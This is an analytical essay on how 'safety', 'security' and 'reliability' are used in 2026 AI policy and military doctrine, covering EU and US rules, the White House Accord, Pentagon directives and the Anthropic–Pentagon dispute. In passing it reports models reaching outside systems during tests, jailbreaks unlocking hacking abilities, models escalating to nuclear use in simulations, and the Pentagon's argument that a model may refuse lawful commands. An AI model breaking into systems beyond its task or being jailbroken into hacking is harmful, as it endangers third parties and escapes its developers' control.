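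Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrain deployment by making a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though the Act does not require a company to get permission before each release.

Neither approach covers the armed forces. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. A European developer that refused a military use could therefore rely only on its contract. The intelligence agency's summariser would fall outside the Act, but the same software might be covered if a police force bought it for criminal investigations. The exclusion exists because the EU's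 treaties leave national security to the member states, not because military errors are thought to do less harm. Armed forces write their own rules, as the Pentagon did in a January 2026 memorandum.

### A voluntary framework

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking, which gave the US government its own reason to worry about powerful models. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which criticises "overly burdensome regulation" and never uses the word "safety".

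Trump's order gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability and decide what result would make a model a "covered frontier model". This capability threshold is like those in companies' frontier safety frameworks, except that the public cannot see it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify. The order does not mention CAISI, although its parent body, NIST, is among those consulted.

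Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and help choose those partners. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

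The order therefore asks for some restraint but does not require it. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order ruled out an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, but built what such an agency would need. Once the government can measure whether a model has become dangerous, it needs only the legal power to act on the result.

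### Nineteen days without Fable

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a power it already had when Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it shut off both models for everyone.

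The government feared that attackers could "jailbreak" the models, or trick them into ignoring their safeguards. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that researchers had found a way to access the models' full hacking abilities, which included finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a much milder account. The company had seen the technique find only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without any trick. It thought no developer could yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. Anthropic argued that almost no company could release anything new if one narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model.

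Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. But Anthropic's argument shows a gap in the government's case. The government took a product off the market because its safeguards were not dependable enough, without saying how dependable they had to be. Requiring no jailbreaks at all would rule out every model. A standard based on models already on sale might have allowed Fable, unless its greater abilities made each successful jailbreak more dangerous.

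The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown reports that the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department had long advised publicly that using software over the internet is not an export. An official told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the action and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

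On 26 June Lutnick exempted a group of trusted partners, which let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic agreed to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release. It also offered to work with other companies on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which might eventually provide the missing threshold. Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, though researchers usually mean something else by that word.

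### Whether this was licensing

The government asked OpenAI for a limited release of GPT-5.6 instead of sending it a letter. On 26 June OpenAI released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. By early July it had approval for a broad release.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the June withdrawal a "stark contradiction" of the order. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also describes the arrangement as involuntary preapproval in practice.

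The contradiction is less clear in law, because Section 3(c) only rules out reading a licensing power into that section of the order, and Lutnick relied on export-control law instead. But the critics have a good case in practice, since a company that has just watched a competitor lose its best product for nineteen days will probably agree to a "voluntary" request.

The administration could defend a rule against foreign users by saying that it had always wanted to keep dangerous technology from adversaries, as Vance said in Paris, and that export controls are the usual way to do so. But that doesn't explain why GPT-5.6 was at first unavailable to most Americans. *Transformer*, an AI newsletter, suspected in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* that the government wanted to punish Anthropic, with which it was already in dispute over military uses of Claude. That may have been part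 of the reason, but the request to OpenAI suggests that officials were also worried about the models.

Whatever its motive, the Trump administration was deciding who could use two companies' newest models, even though it had rejected the language of restraint. Biden's order, which Trump had revoked as a burden on innovation, did not have the government decide who could use a model.

Leading companies met officials at the White House in early August to settle the framework, but Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government has not published it. In mid-October outsiders still didn't know which models it covered, as Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions*. A developer outside the discussions would find it hard to comply with the framework, or even to know whether it should.

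### The White House Accord

The word "safety" returned in the autumn, after a series of accidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests. On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

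- Controls inside the company monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks them independently.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

These measures mostly concern dependable performance, and together they could produce assurance, meaning evidence that a system meets its risk threshold. None requires a company to withhold a model. Under the Seoul commitments, a company that could not reduce an intolerable risk had to stop. The Accord calls for a company to fix any problems it finds in its checks but does not specify what should happen to the model in the meantime.

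Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". The Accord leaves room for later laws.

On 3 December the White House published a schedule for the companies. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

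The auditors arrive a month before the standards are due, which is awkward. The companies also write the standards themselves, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company had met a weak one. Outside auditors would still be better than companies assessing themselves, provided the auditors have access to the models and can publish their findings.

On the day of the Accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". According to Dickey's *AI by any other name*, the order left existing legal definitions unchanged at first. But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition. Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still wrote "AI"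 more than two months after the order.

The change matters for safety because researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people. The new federal usage includes spam filters, so a ban on superintelligence would cover them too. The Accord's title has the same ambiguity, since the Accord is about the AI that companies are building now.

### Whether "security" or "standards" is a better word

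"Security" has some advantages over "safety". It is narrower, so a small institute can do a good job of testing whether models help with cyber attacks or weapons without also having to settle what counts as a fair loan decision. It also attracts support from politicians who hear "safety" as a call to stop building. CAISI's tests have continued under an administration that dislikes the old name, and keeping that name might have lost the institute its funding. The word "standards" is also useful because it suggests something definite that a company can pass or fail.

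One problem with the word "security" is that it draws attention to attackers, and some of the most worrying events of 2026 had none. When a model under test breaks into another company's system without anyone asking it to, the victim has a security problem, but the developer has a safety problem in Lin and colleagues' sense, because the harm was unintended. An office that looked only for attackers could miss the cause. The British institute also studies loss of control, so its staff evidently don't interpret "security" that narrowly.

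Calling a policy "security" also makes secrecy easier to justify. The NSA has a good reason to keep its hacking tests classified, since publishing them would help attackers and let developers train their models to look harmless. But that reason doesn't seem to cover the rest of the framework, such as how a company can appeal or who chooses the trusted partners. Under Singhal's distinction between safety and security, the public needs to know what level of risk a safety rule tolerates, but the owner of a security policy can keep it private.

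The word "standards" avoids these associations because it doesn't specify what the standards are for. A standard could limit how often a model gives wrong answers, how easily people can jailbreak it, or how freely it criticises a government. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek covered all three to some degree.

"Security" therefore seems a reasonable name for an institute that mostly tests for weapons and hacking risks, but a poor one for AI policy as a whole. A policy's name has also been a weak guide to the duties it imposes. Officials who avoided the word "safety" took the strictest American action, and the declaration that used the word most imposed no requirements.

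| Text | Date | Sense of "safety" | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Both | None in law |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | Restraint | Voluntary promise to stop if risks are intolerable |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law from 2024; main duties due later | Dependable performance | Reduce risk to an acceptable level; ensure accuracy and human oversight |
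| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | Both | Test models and reduce systemic risks; withdraw a model if the Commission requires it |
| Vance's Paris speech | February 2025 | Restraint, which he rejects for American developers | None |
| Renaming of the British institute | February 2025 | Replaced by "security" | None for companies |
| Renaming of the American institute | June 2025 | Replaced by "standards" | None for companies |
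| Executive order on innovation and security | 2 June 2026 | Word absent; voluntary restraint | None; companies may offer up to 30 days' early access |
| Export-control letter to Anthropic | 12 June 2026 | Restraint, on grounds of national security | Get a licence before giving any foreign national access |
| White House Accord | 29 September 2026 | Mainly dependable performance | Voluntary controls, audits and board oversight |
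| Order to say "super intelligence" | 29 September 2026 | None | Federal agencies must change their wording |

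## Reliability and restraint in military doctrine

Armies buy weapons to do harm, so they can't call a weapon unsafe merely because it kills people. They have mostly used "safety" to mean avoiding harm that nobody on their side wanted, such as a shell exploding in the gun, a missile hitting a friendly aircraft or a bomb landing on a school. Safety in this sense means dependable performance, and it doesn't include protecting the enemy.

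In Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Patriot is an air-defence system that can track and engage missiles largely automatically. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that its operators had learned to trust it unconditionally. A Pentagon task force later found that the operators had no way to question the system's sensors when its assumptions no longer held.

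An army could respond by making Patriot better at recognising friendly aircraft, which would make the system more reliable. Or it could require a person to confirm the target before Patriot fires. That would be a restraint, and it could lead to deaths when a real missile is seconds away. Military rules for AI contain both kinds of remedy, but armed forces place most of the restraints on themselves.

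### The 2020 principles and their copies

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles requiring its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) gives their wording. "Reliable" AI has "explicit, well-defined uses", and the Pentagon must test its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service. "Governable" AI fulfils its intended functions, but people keep "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

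The principle of reliability treats safety as one part of reliability, whereas an engineer would say that reliability is one contributor to safety. The principle also restrains deployment more than its name suggests, because it requires explicit, well-defined uses, and a general-purpose language model has none. On a strict reading, an agency that had tested a model on summarizing field reports would have to test it again before an officer used it to plan a route.

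NATO adopted six AI principles in October 2021 and kept them when it revised its AI strategy in 2024. They are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The passages on reliability and governability closely follow the Pentagon's, which also call for well-defined uses and the ability to switch a system off.

The United States took similar ideas to a wider group of countries with the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 have endorsed. The declaration calls for rigorous testing, trained operators, legal reviews and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but it is not legally binding. Its clearest restraint was a provision in the first version, from February 2023, that called on states to keep human control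 over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The final version, from November 2023, omitted that provision.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued its main rules on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012 and last updated them in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Edwards (2023) reports in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapon Systems Directive* that the directive is meant to prevent "unintended engagements", or attacks that nobody in charge meant to make. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defense secretary, said the update would help keep the United States a global leader in "safety".

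A new weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself normally has to go through these steps:

1. Three senior officials approve it before formal development begins.
2. Engineers test it in realistic conditions, against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. If it can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or ask an operator.
3. Three senior officials approve it again before troops receive it.
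4. If a later change to its algorithms, targets or surroundings takes it outside what the officials approved, the reviews start again.

The testing concerns reliability, and the engineers must follow MIL-STD-882. Senior officials' power to stop a weapon is a restraint. The directive also requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". A ship's gun may have to fire at an incoming missile before anybody can react, so the judgment may come earlier, when the captain decides to switch the gun to automatic. Operator-supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against objects such as missiles don't need the senior review.

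The directive bans no weapon and does not require a "human in the loop", as the Washington think tank CSIS pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the 2023 revision. The revision did not change this. Yet a defence official, in a statement printed in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, said the Pentagon maintains in the directive that "a human operator has always been in the loop". That would be a stricter rule than the Pentagon has. An army could follow every step above and still field a weapon that attacks without a human decision.

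The directive also leaves out systems that are not weapons. A model that recommends targets to a person is arguably outside it, even if the person approves nearly every recommendation. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would be a large change, because the directive could then cover an intelligence summariser if a targeting team relied on it.

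The directive's future is unclear. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* said that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the 2023 version still appears to be in force.

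Congress may put some of this doctrine into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. The bill would make the senior reviews compulsory and explain what human judgment involves, including supervision, a way to stop the system, manual control and records of how the system chose its targets. It would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon.

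A law would be harder to change than a directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite by itself. The Pentagon is in a hurry to bring its scattered drone programmes together under a planned Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command should reach its first working stage by 1 October 2027.

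### China, France and Britain

China told a UN meeting in 2022 that some autonomous weapons are unacceptable, and listed five characteristics of them: they are lethal, work without any human intervention, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and can learn to do more than people expect. China seems to consider a weapon unacceptable only if it has all five, in which case the ban covers almost nothing, because adding an off switch would be enough to exempt a weapon. This was a diplomatic position, though, and outsiders know much less about the Chinese army's internal rules. The United States and China have come closer on nuclear weapons, with Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreeing in November 2024 that people should control the decision to use them.

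France has renounced fully autonomous lethal weapons but allows ones with some autonomy that stay under human command. Britain says it will not develop weapons that identify and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase about as open to interpretation as the American one. Its defence ministry's 2024 rules for military AI are titled *Dependable AI in Defence*, which plainly expresses the engineers' meaning of safety.

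### The memorandum of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, sent senior commanders an AI strategy for what the administration calls the Department of War (2026). He ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and set up seven projects to lead the change, ranging from drone swarms to office work.

In the most quoted sentence of the memorandum, Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A safety engineer would also compare the harm from using a technology with the harm from doing without it, but Hegseth estimates neither risk and doesn't explain what he means by alignment. He may well be right about a model that drafts emails, but for a model that helps choose targets, the answer depends on how often it is wrong and who dies as a result.

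Hegseth wants the latest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this "a primary procurement criterion". According to Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, approval to run new software on a military network takes three to six months or more in the services he studied, the Army, Navy and Air Force. To meet the 30-day target, officials would have to do the checks much faster or drop some of them.

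Hegseth suggests which he has in mind when he calls for eliminating "blockers" to data sharing, network approvals, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which puts testing and certification among the policies that get in the way, although a blocker to testing might literally be anything that delays a test. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. The five principles and most of Directive 3000.09 are department policy, so the board could apparently waive parts of them too. Congress has shown some interest in such exceptions. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* covers the notification of waivers under the directive.

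Hegseth also gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, and wants models without usage policies that "may limit lawful military applications". This clause, which became the centre of the quarrel with Anthropic, removes suppliers' restraints but leaves legal ones in place. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) notes that the strategy doesn't mention ethical use but doesn't explicitly rescind the Pentagon's policy on human control either. But Hegseth ordered officials to align all existing AI guidance with the memorandum, which leaves the standing of the 2020 principles in some doubt.

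The memorandum requires little proof that the Pentagon's AI systems work, which weakens the argument that the Pentagon is giving up restraints imposed by suppliers in exchange for such proof. Officials are to measure how fast they deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, and future funding will depend mainly on use and effect. A popular system with a high error rate might do well on those measures, as might an accurate one. The memorandum therefore loosens both suppliers' restraints and the checks on reliability, while leaving the law of war unchanged.

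Trump's June memorandum comes closer to exchanging restraint for reliability. It requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and defines each word. Reliability, for example, is the ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". It also orders standard methods for testing military AI within 120 days, and directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade a system that troops depend on, or prevent its use. The army keeps its own ability to turn systems off, which the 2020 principles called for. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum directs no funding to assurance and doesn't name an office to be responsible for it. The memorandum does specify who must write the test methods, but it doesn't specify who must run the tests.

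Neither memorandum contains the word "safety", but the June one covers much of what engineers mean by it. According to a Fudan University commentary on the June memorandum, Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision of the directive, sees considerable continuity with the Biden years in how the memorandum makes commanders responsible for AI.

### The case that speed makes systems reliable

The Pentagon argues for speed in military AI partly as a way to win and partly as a way to make the tools reliable. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, says, "Speed defines victory in the AI era". Hegseth proposes "continuous field experimentation", in which operators get new tools early, report problems within days and receive updates "faster than the enemy can adapt".

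Reliability depends on conditions, and in war an enemy changes them on purpose. A drone that passed every test last year may be useless against this year's jamming. Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* describes how Ukraine has constantly updated its Delta battlefield system during the war, but also warns that quick wartime innovations can introduce unvetted software. In December 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon test weapons in repeated rounds with continuing advice from their users, but it also wanted testers involved from the start.

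Whether field use improves a system depends mostly on whether anyone discovers its mistakes. A drone operator usually knows within seconds if the drone misses a tank. But if a model marks a family home as a command post and a missile destroys the home, the military may record the strike as a success. Further use would then increase confidence in the model without improving it.

With enough testers, the intelligence agency could test carefully within the 30-day limit. At 2,000 reports a day, it could produce in 15 days the 30,000 summaries it needs to show that errors are rarer than one in 10,000. But someone would have to compare each summary with its original. At ten minutes each, that would take 5,000 hours, or about 42 people working eight hours a day for those 15 days. The agency would have to repeat much of this work for the next model.

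### How military AI has performed

The most recent public figures on the accuracy of Project Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting programme, are from 2024. Kane and Chaudhry report that in evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps it identified objects correctly 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts. Bloomberg reported that year that its accuracy fell below 30% in snow. This is the same problem of distributional shift that the cleaning robot faces, except that an enemy can deliberately choose conditions in which the system performs badly. The models have certainly changed since then, and nobody outside the programme knows whether the gap with human analysts has closed. Kuntz (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence And War* that the Pentagon lacks the tools to predict how accurate and robust its algorithms will be, which endangers both its success in battle and its compliance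 with the law of war.

The Pentagon has used Maven heavily anyway. In Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 American campaign against Iran, it used Claude through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The programme says it has since reached 5,000 in a day. Military doctrine calls for someone to identify each target, estimate the harm to civilians and review the strike's legality. If 100 people each spent eight hours checking 5,000 targets, they would have under ten minutes per target, or about three minutes per step. At a Washington hearing in September, critics warned that targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

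Requiring human judgment does little to restrain the use of force if reviewers spend only seconds on each decision. *+972 Magazine* reported that Israel's Lavender system flagged some 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, that officers put its error rate at about 10%, and that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each decision. At that error rate, roughly 3,700 people would have been wrongly flagged. The Israeli military disputes parts of the report.

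An American strike on an Iranian school killed 156 people, 120 of them children. Kane and Chaudhry write that the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases rather than a discrete error by a model. A more accurate model might have made no difference. The case supports Leveson's view that safety is a property of the whole system, and it suggests that buying a better model would not by itself make an army's operations safe.

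Some military uses of AI have no error rate to measure. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war was rare, but no model ever chose an option to concede or surrender. The study tested only three models, now out of date, in a simulation with no real lives at stake, and the models may have treated it as a game to win.

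An earlier study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024), included the comparison with human experts that Payne's lacks. It gave 214 national security experts and a set of language models the same imaginary crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed on particular actions, and were sometimes more aggressive. It's hard to say which of them was right, because an imaginary crisis has no correct answer to check decisions against, whereas a tester can count the tanks a model misidentifies. For decisions like these, more testing can show whether a model is consistent but not whether it is wise, which is a good reason to leave the decisions to people.

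### Fewer people to check

The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether the Pentagon's weapons work. It oversees the tests that the armed services run and gives an independent assessment. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 people to 30 civilians and 15 service members. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* reports that he justified the cut by saying the office performed "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions" and slowed weapons delivery.

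A year after the reorganisation, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that it had streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle, and without the expertise to oversee some programmes. According to GAO figures in a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, which is fewer than the 42 people needed to check one summariser. Hegseth had counted 94 staff, presumably because some of the 126 posts were vacant. The number of programmes under oversight fell from 265 to 173, so each civilian post went from covering about two programmes to nearly six.

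The office covers even less of the fast-track work. In February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one of the Pentagon's rapid routes for buying weapons, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". Liang adds that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, while the Senate committee wants to make it responsible for checking autonomous weapons.

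None of this proves that any weapon has become less safe. In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025), former officials said the cuts might reduce the quality of the second opinions but not affect safety. They may be right about faults such as a missile exploding in its launcher, because the services have every reason to test for those themselves. The services have less reason to look for faults that would make a favoured programme look bad or that mostly hurt foreign civilians. If the office finds fewer faults after the cuts, nobody will know whether the weapons actually had fewer.

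Kane and Chaudhry think weak testing will eventually slow the Pentagon down, because soldiers stop using tools they don't trust. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, but he and Kane want faster security approvals for new models, provided that someone separately checks how accurate they are. They also report that the seven leading projects missed the July deadline for their first demonstrations, so removing rules was apparently not enough to make even these projects fast.

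### Safeguards an army would choose

Mieke Eoyang, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, argues in Defense One's *Military AI needs guardrails* (2025) that armed forces need safeguards for their own protection. She accepts that some civilian safeguards, such as discouraging users from killing people, make no sense in an army. But she thinks removing them all without replacements could have severe consequences.

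Eoyang's examples are mostly about the army's own users. A spy with stolen passwords could log in as a legitimate user. A disgruntled soldier could ask a model how to evade security and sell secrets, which Edward Snowden needed years of experience to do. Someone who guards nuclear weapons could come to believe, after long conversations with a chatbot, that the world is a simulation. Eoyang wants the Pentagon and AI companies to work out which requests a model should block, answer in a safer way, or report to a commander.

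These are restraints meant to keep the army working. That makes Eoyang's argument persuasive to people who dislike the word "safety", but she doesn't estimate the harm of reporting users to their commanders. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform is meant for three million people. If 300 of them were planning something harmful, a monitor that caught 99% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would report 297 real threats and about 30,000 innocent people. Soldiers who heard about the false alarms might stop asking a model about anything personal, including their mental health. Having a trained reviewer read the reports before any commander does would help, though that would also require staff.

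Hegseth's contract clause doesn't prevent any of this. The Pentagon can still order whatever safeguards it wants from a supplier, but under the clause the supplier can't insist on limiting a lawful use against the Pentagon's wishes.

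## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In January 2026, Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". The Pentagon was already negotiating with Anthropic over two use restrictions that the company refused to drop. The talks ended in a government ban and two lawsuits. Much of the argument was about reliability, but the two sides meant different things by it.

### From contract to courtroom

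American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for the public. For example, they allowed offensive cyber operations. But they always forbade mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", which Anthropic also describes as the use of fully autonomous weapons.

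In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform, and told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that one threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

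The main events since then are:

- **26 February:** Amodei publicly refuses.
- **27 February:** Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. Hegseth announces the supply-chain label and forbids military contractors to do any business with the company.
- **3 March:** Hegseth signs the formal determination, which reaches Anthropic the next day.
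- **9 March:** Anthropic sues in California and in Washington.
- **26 March:** Judge Lin, in California, issues an injunction that suspends the measures before her.
- **8 April:** The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refuses to suspend the measure before it.
- **27 August:** Judge Lin rules for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.
- **25 September:** The D.C. Circuit rules for the Pentagon by two votes to one.
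- **13 October:** Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case.

The rulings can coexist because Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes. Judge Lin set aside one designation. The D.C. Circuit upheld the other, which Congress allows only that court to review, and it is still in force. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to hear the case because that court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

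### Two exceptions on different grounds

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei explains his refusal and defends the two restrictions differently. He calls mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Amodei argues that where such surveillance is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up with the technology.

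A better model would make this worse. Suppose a surveillance programme covers 340 million people and wrongly flags one in 1,000 as suspicious, or 340,000 people. A model a hundred times more accurate would wrongly flag only 3,400. That benefits the other 336,600, but the government has still gone through everybody's records and now has a more accurate account of their lives.

Anthropic also gave the Pentagon a reason based on reliability. According to Judge Lin, the company warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Making Claude more reliable could resolve that concern without addressing Anthropic's main objection.

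A change in the law could remove the main objection, depending on the change. If Congress banned the practice, Anthropic's restriction would be redundant, since "all lawful uses" would no longer include it. If Congress debated the practice and openly authorised it, Anthropic could no longer blame an outdated law. It would have to make the different but respectable argument that a company may refuse to help with something a democracy has chosen.

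Amodei argues that today's models are "simply not reliable enough" to select and attack targets without human involvement. He accepts that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical" to national defence, and says the Pentagon turned down an offer to work together on making the models more reliable. He also argues that such weapons need oversight that does not yet exist.

This restraint is meant to ensure reliable performance, so it ought to be temporary. If a future model mistook civilian cars for military ones less often than trained soldiers do, and the necessary oversight were in place, Amodei's stated reasons would no longer apply. However, his statement doesn't specify what error rate would be acceptable or who would measure it. The Pentagon could reasonably suspect that a supplier with no stated threshold would never judge its model ready.

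Amodei may have further reasons. In a January essay he discussed autonomous weapons alongside surveillance and called for "bright red lines" against "AI-enabled totalitarianism". Making a weapon more reliable would not ease that fear, because it would also make the weapon more useful to a tyrant. But the refusal rests mainly on reliability, so a contract could have allowed autonomous weapons once a model passed an agreed test. The Pentagon might have accepted this more readily than a flat ban, although the two sides would still have had to agree on the test.

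### The Pentagon's case that restrictions are unreliable

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote the four-page memorandum that justified the designation. He has also warned of "ineffective weapons". Put together from what he, Hegseth and their supporters have said, the Pentagon's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The law and the chain of command decide how the armed forces use a tool, and its supplier does not.
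2. Anthropic builds its own policies into Claude.
3. A model with its maker's policies built in may refuse a commander's lawful order, or carry it out badly.
4. A tool that may fail a commander is unreliable, and its failure can get troops killed.
5. Anthropic's restrictions are therefore a reliability risk in themselves.

Anthropic agrees that military commanders should make operational decisions. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei says that no private company should have a role in those decisions, and describes the two exceptions as limits on broad kinds of use. An army that hires a civilian ship on condition that it carries no ammunition still commands its own operations, though it needs another ship for the ammunition.

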